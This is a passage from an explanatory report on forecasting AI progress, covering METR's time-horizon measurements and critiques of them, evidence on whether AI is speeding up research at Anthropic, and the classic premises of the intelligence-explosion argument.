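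An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours.

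A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, so running it again would not have helped with those.

The human completion times are the weakest part of the method. METR's contractors are new to the code, so their times are probably too long. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small, biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

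ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human task times affect the trend. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

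An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and AI's progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this and asked METR for it. So far, criticism has cast much less doubt on the slope than on the individual horizons.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

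The first results appeared in March 2025. A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons. The first five rows below use the new estimates.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
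|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

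The new tasks also made the trend line steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The AI models had not changed, so extending the line in February gave an earlier date than in December partly because METR had changed its tasks.

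The choice of period matters even more. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, these are the horizons that three of METR's doubling times imply for the end of 2026:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and added a little in case the faster trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

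By then the best models were failing very few of METR's long tasks, and METR can place the 50% point on the curve accurately only if a model fails a fair number of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one extra success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

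METR released harder tasks in November 2026, with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says some abilities are still growing exponentially. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, and the models did worse on the judgment tasks. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

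### An S-curve through the same points

An exponential curve and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025. Growth on an S-curve is fastest at the inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. They found that this point had passed on 6 June 2025. Their curve also fitted better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340.

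That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve that overestimates it tenfold is off by only 18 seconds. The newest model's horizon was 173 minutes, so a 10% error there is 17 minutes. The S-curve therefore had to fit the last few models well, but its fit to the early ones hardly mattered. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight.

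Later models have also passed the S-curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at its inflection point. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that June, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be near three and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the original tasks in December 2025, though the interval included the ceiling. The lower bound for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and adjusting for the same increase would still leave Mythos Preview's lower bound above five hours.

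A second model by Ge and colleagues, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve. In their fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for the reasoning training. They also prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, the product keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. Years of steady growth could therefore come from a series of inventions, each leveling off as the next takes over. If so, the trend will continue only as long as people keep making new inventions.

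Ge and colleagues mainly want to show how fragile the forecasts are, and they do not claim to have shown that AI progress is levelling off. They had few models to work with and tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say the data cannot rule out either that or a levelling off.

METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The first is a good reason to use an exponential over the next year or so. The second also means that nobody can estimate from METR's data how far away a ceiling is.

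### Will the causes last?

Heinz von Foerster's failed projection of world population seemed to work for thirty years. It implied about 5.0 billion people in 1990, and there were about 5.3 billion. For 2010 it implied almost 11 billion, but there were about 7 billion. Growth began to slow in 1968, but for more than twenty years afterward the totals still gave no reason to doubt the curve.

Demographers did better by forecasting births and deaths separately and allowing for falling birth rates. In 1958 the United Nations predicted a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and it was about 6.1 billion. Someone watching the growth rate could also have noticed the slowdown in the 1970s. The equivalent for AI is to check whether the doubling time is getting longer. In METR's data up to January 2026, it was getting shorter.

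*METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that the recent pace probably came from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024 and will not last. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could expand it quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The post predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It also argues that total computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate for long after 2030, because that would cost trillions of dollars.

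The models of early 2026 showed no such slowdown, though their intervals are too wide to rule one out. AI's help with research might also offset a slowdown. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier.

### From benchmarks to work inside AI companies

A forecast of METR's horizon, however accurate, applies only to the kind of task METR uses. Witkin points out that these tasks involve no other people or agents and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR rates tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports an average of 3.2 for the two harder sets of tasks, whereas writing a good research paper would rate at least 9.

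Time horizons are very different for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer by looking at its screen. The trends were similar, but the horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Automatic scoring matters too. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks.

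In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is far larger than forecasters assume. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the time horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

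Those benchmark estimates are inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. When the rule was devised, the longest 80% horizon METR had published was about four hours, for Mythos Preview, so the estimates extend the rule to models beyond those it was based on. A model that scores five points too high on the index will seem to have twice its real horizon.

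*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) bases its figures on tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a person to step in at least once.

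OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from a METR-style curve drawn through those figures, using each group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
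| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, especially for 80% success, which lies well outside the two groups. But it shows why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but the horizon at 80% hardly changed. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

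The gap between the two horizons widened because success now depends less on a task's length. In October, agents did almost as well on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, but their results varied greatly with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. The 16-minute figure therefore does not mean that agents are useless for longer work, since they complete a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a day.

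Failures unrelated to task length can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because the researcher was unclear or a tool was broken. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. If β is 1, these failures cut the 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon the agent would have without them. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but nobody knows exactly how common they are.

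Two other considerations reduce the gap. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers have also been giving agents more complex work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But researchers presumably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail, so the success rate across all research work would be lower than OpenAI's figures.

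Early in 2026, before OpenAI or Google had published its data, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that the gap wasn't growing rapidly. Naam thinks it is growing every month. Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast than its present size. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If AI improves more slowly at real work than on the benchmark, the delay is longer for forecasts of more distant dates. OpenAI's data cover only a few months and Google's cover a single period, so neither is enough yet to show whether the gap is growing.

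The same Redwood post found a large gap in the other direction. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, it estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected only about a fourfold gap. In the author's trials, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects, although the code was poor.

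Models are easier to train on tasks whose results are easy to check. On these tasks, a model can also write its own tests and correct its work until it passes, so an early bad decision seldom ruins the project. When results are hard to check, the agent has to make good decisions the first time. When the author gave an agent a difficult AI research problem, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

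According to the post, most AI research at the leading companies is not the easy type, because experiments are expensive to run or need judgment to design and interpret. These trends therefore give much more support to a forecast that AI will soon rewrite large programs than to a forecast that it will soon direct a research group.

### How to check a trend chart

A reader can test almost any chart of AI progress with five steps:

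1. Count the test items that are hard enough to challenge the newest models. If there are only a handful, treat the last points on the chart as rough guesses.
2. Cover the last year of data, extend the earlier line, and see how far it misses the points you covered.
3. Change one choice that the chart's makers could reasonably have made differently, such as the starting year or the success rate, and see how far the forecast date moves.
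4. List what the extended line needs by the forecast date, such as money, chips or new training methods, and ask who will supply it.
5. Find a measurement from ordinary work over the same months, and compare its growth rate with the chart's.

If AI performance on ordinary work is behind the chart but improving at the same rate, the forecast date moves later by the time needed for the doublings in the gap. If it is improving more slowly, the date depends on that slower rate. A chart that fails only the fifth step can still be a good guide to next year's benchmark scores.

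## What would show that AI is speeding up AI research?

Many forecasts of rapid change, including *AI 2027*, depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research. This raises the questions of whether progress has accelerated, whether AI is the cause, and whether the acceleration will continue.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. A company that doubles its research staff may progress faster with no help from AI. And if each improvement takes more work to find than the last, AI could be doing half of the research while progress stays at its old pace. So AI may be helping even if the trend line is steady, and an engineer doing a week's work in a day isn't proof that models are improving faster.

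The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI helps them | People misjudge their own speed |
| Lines of code | How much one part of the work has changed | More code may not mean more research |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | What AI can do once someone has set the problem | Other steps may be what holds research back |
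| Controlled experiments | Whether AI makes people finish tasks faster | They cover single tasks, not a whole company |
| Measured rates of progress | Whether models are improving faster | They don't identify the cause |

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on a whole AI company, which would mean taking AI away from half of its research teams. Judging whether AI is causing any speedup therefore requires combining several imperfect measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

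### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. If the programmers had chosen, they might have used AI mostly on the easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

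Developers in the trial expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

This trial tested a few people who knew their code very well and used the tools of early 2025. It doesn't prove that AI is no help to programmers in general, although people often cite it that way. The gap between what the participants believed and what METR measured is more relevant now, because many claims about AI's effect on research rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

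METR repeated the experiment with later tools. In February 2026, it estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For newly recruited programmers, it estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

But METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. If half of all programmers worked twice as fast with AI and wouldn't give it up, while the other half gained nothing, a trial that only the second half joined would find no effect. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which quotes METR's explanation, describes two more problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people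 who ran several AI agents at once. METR concluded that the AI of late 2025 probably did speed programmers up, but it could not tell by how much.

### What staff surveys measure

Surveys of Anthropic's staff have produced rising estimates of uplift, meaning how much more a person produces with AI than without it. A thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong reports a median of twofold among the heaviest users in late 2025. In March 2026, the median among 130 research staff was about fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated their uplift at around twelvefold on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier.

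Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. People put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. The rise over time is slightly more informative than any single figure, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. But the exaggeration may have grown as people gave AI more work that they would never have bothered to do themselves.

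A fourfold uplift from AI can also mean several things, which Ryan Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It could mean that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because extra people get in each other's way. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That number can be very high even if AI hardly helps the company, since last week's work may include a dashboard that nobody needed.

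METR (2026) still considers surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are cheap, and some questions are hard to study any other way. In its May 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

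METR still agreed with the conclusion. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that it could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The case is a reminder to judge an argument separately from its conclusion, and to apply the same standard to surveys whether they suggest that nothing is happening or that a great deal is.

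### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports figures based on code produced rather than on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the new code in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

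Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research that much code would produce. Kwa starts from a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β, which is a guess. U is 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

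Kwa finds that U stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether extra code is worth little without more of researchers' other work, such as thinking and planning experiments, or can easily replace that work. In the first case, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. That gain would free a lot of time for the other work. In the second case, they would spend most of their time coding, and a roughly fivefold hourly gain would be enough.

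The calculation is more vulnerable to doubts about the code itself. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more cautious model then gives an uplift of about two. Researchers may also write code that adds little to their research, because AI makes it easy or because they enjoy it. On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the central estimate of 2.5.

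Some months earlier, Greenblatt had made a lower estimate. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity uplift in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, and guessed 1.55 times, with low confidence. Greenblatt made this estimate before Anthropic published its code figures, and revised it sharply after METR's assessment in November.

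Even a correct estimate of uplift is not an estimate of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If staff work X times as fast and the company's computing power doesn't change, Greenblatt's rough formula is:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

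| Source of the estimate | Staff speed | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's central estimate from code | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.9 times |

Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. If it were 0.3 or 0.7, which Greenblatt also finds plausible, staff who work four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1. Kwa and Greenblatt therefore disagree less about progress than their estimates of uplift suggest, and neither estimate alone would mean that progress had doubled.

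Anthropic's June figures also include tests of AI's research ability. With each model release, the company measures how much the model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge rated Mythos Preview's choice better than the person's 64% of the time. Because the test included only cases where the researcher had gone wrong, it doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general. People also still choose which problems to work on, and if that is what limits research, even superhuman code optimisation will do little to speed it up.

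### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures on the computing power used in training, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's account at length, notes that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and the public version is much less complete.

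METR's main public measure of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which does not account for flaws in the index.

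Including unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October and were better than any model the public had seen. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

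The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If the larger run accounts for five of those points, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one, which matches Ord's estimate.

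METR also raises the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal year in the same example would have added 13 points instead of 10, the past year was only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. The acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

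METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a factor of about two. This makes it unlikely that one odd model or benchmark produced the result. These checks don't address the objection that the whole index consists of tasks that are easy to score, and that AI may be improving faster on those than on messier work. The index could also understate AI progress. Improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

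Overall, the evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is good. Even on Ord's reading, progress is 40% faster than before. The evidence that the pace has doubled is weaker, and it applies to one company over one year.

### Is AI the cause?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

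METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs have grown, but they were also growing before October 2025. If compute triples every year, it contributes about the same amount of progress every year, so it can explain an acceleration only if it starts growing faster. METR's finding also counts against Ord's reading of the Mythos jump, but outsiders cannot compare the two properly because Anthropic redacted METR's breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms.

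The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest instead that Anthropic's research may have produced more because the company put more into it. METR has ruled out training compute, so the extra inputs would have to be something else, such as researchers, training data or computing power for experiments. Anthropic could afford more of these. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that the company's revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

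To make progress 1.9 times as fast without AI's help, the company would need roughly 2.4 times the research labour and experiment compute that sustained its old pace, according to Greenblatt's formula. The number of staff would have to rise by more than that, because adding people helps less than speeding up the people already there. A company expanding this quickly could grow that much, so the explanation is worth checking against Anthropic's actual figures. METR saw its staff numbers, but the public has not.

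According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. That is a good argument against a single event, such as the purchase of one large dataset, but it is less convincing against inputs that keep growing faster every month. Growing inputs and AI speeding up research also overlap as explanations, because Anthropic's spending on running thousands of AI agents is both an extra input and a use of AI.

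The public evidence that AI is the cause is mostly circumstantial. The acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, mainly by assisting them, and that it was not yet making the most important contributions alone. According to Anthropic's own figures, the share of the company's research that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

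The size of the effect is also plausible. If AI accounted for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, Greenblatt's formula implies that it made staff nearly four times as fast. That is more than Kwa inferred from code written in the spring, but models had improved by October, and Kwa counted only help with coding. This estimate is far below the twelvefold gain staff reported.

A better test would compare different parts of the company. Progress should have sped up most in the kinds of research where AI helps most if AI is the cause, and on the teams that hired most if extra staff are the cause. METR had survey results for each team and separate measures of progress in several areas, so it may have been able to make part of this comparison. Without the comparison, a reader can reasonably believe that AI caused a substantial share of the acceleration, but has little reason to think that share is 80%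 rather than 50%.

### Will it continue?

METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress within the next 12 months. It considered limits on new algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in its assessment.

How much METR's failure to find a serious bottleneck should reassure or worry anyone depends on how likely its search was to find one. Suppose the chance that such a bottleneck lies within a year was put at 50% before the search. If METR would have found it 60% of the time, and would never have reported one that wasn't there, finding none lowers that chance to 29%. If METR would have found it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. Some bottlenecks are also hard to see before a company reaches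 them, such as a shortage of good research ideas once AI has tested all the obvious ones.

METR warns that more capable AI could speed up research further. The lack of an obvious obstacle over one year supports the forecast that progress at Anthropic will stay faster than it was before October 2025, at least for some months, but it does not establish the stronger claim that such feedback would sustain itself.

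### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the removed evidence included estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say how much they depended on redacted evidence. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

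The redactions also make METR's conclusion harder to challenge. When Ord questioned the test scores, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that they were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, but then even a complete refutation of the public evidence would not refute METR's conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing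 could give them too, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a high estimate of the speedup and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. But it had also promised to take stronger security measures by the time AI was producing two years of progress in one, which favored a figure below two. In August its public risk report put the factor at less than two, and Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic has since stated in a filing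 for the share sale that it has crossed the threshold of two.

METR's independence partly offsets this problem. Anthropic could not rewrite the conclusions, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic's public report, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, the team is less likely to have been looking for one.

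Although METR is independent, nearly all of its data came from Anthropic, so gaps or errors in that data could still affect its conclusions. Two Anthropic employees spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. METR also depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers disagreed.

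A reader can treat METR's conclusion as evidence from a well-informed source. Someone with a 20% prior that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, who gives METR's conclusion a likelihood ratio of 4, should move to 50%. The dozens of newspaper reports of the finding add no further evidence, since they all relied on METR. McCandlish's agreement adds little because it comes from the same internal data. Tadepalli's check used public data, so it adds more.

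Outsiders could test METR's judgment without seeing the redacted evidence. METR could publish dated predictions, such as the score it expects Anthropic's best model to reach by mid-2027, and explain how much lower it would be if the acceleration had been a one-off jump. A second team with the same access could analyse the data without knowing METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let legislators read the full report without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

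## Would faster AI research lead to runaway growth in capability?

METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't show whether the speedup will compound. Each improvement in AI might make the next one come sooner, until AI is far more capable than any person. Or AI might speed up research for a few years and then run out of easy improvements. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a year or two of automated research usually assume that progress will keep accelerating long enough to reach it.

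### The argument in premises

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway growth in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument as premises. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than anyone, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

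1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers limited each premise to cases where nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt research, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Many forecasters now expect the last step to take months or a few years.

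The third premise contains the assumption about growth. Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine could design a better one, not how much better or how soon. If the first redesign improves a machine by 10%, the next by 5%, and each later one by half as much as the one before, the machine keeps improving forever but never becomes more than about 21% better than the original.

Chalmers fills this gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent machines, and by a similar proportion. In support, he says that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the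 thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. Many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability also seem to be different things.

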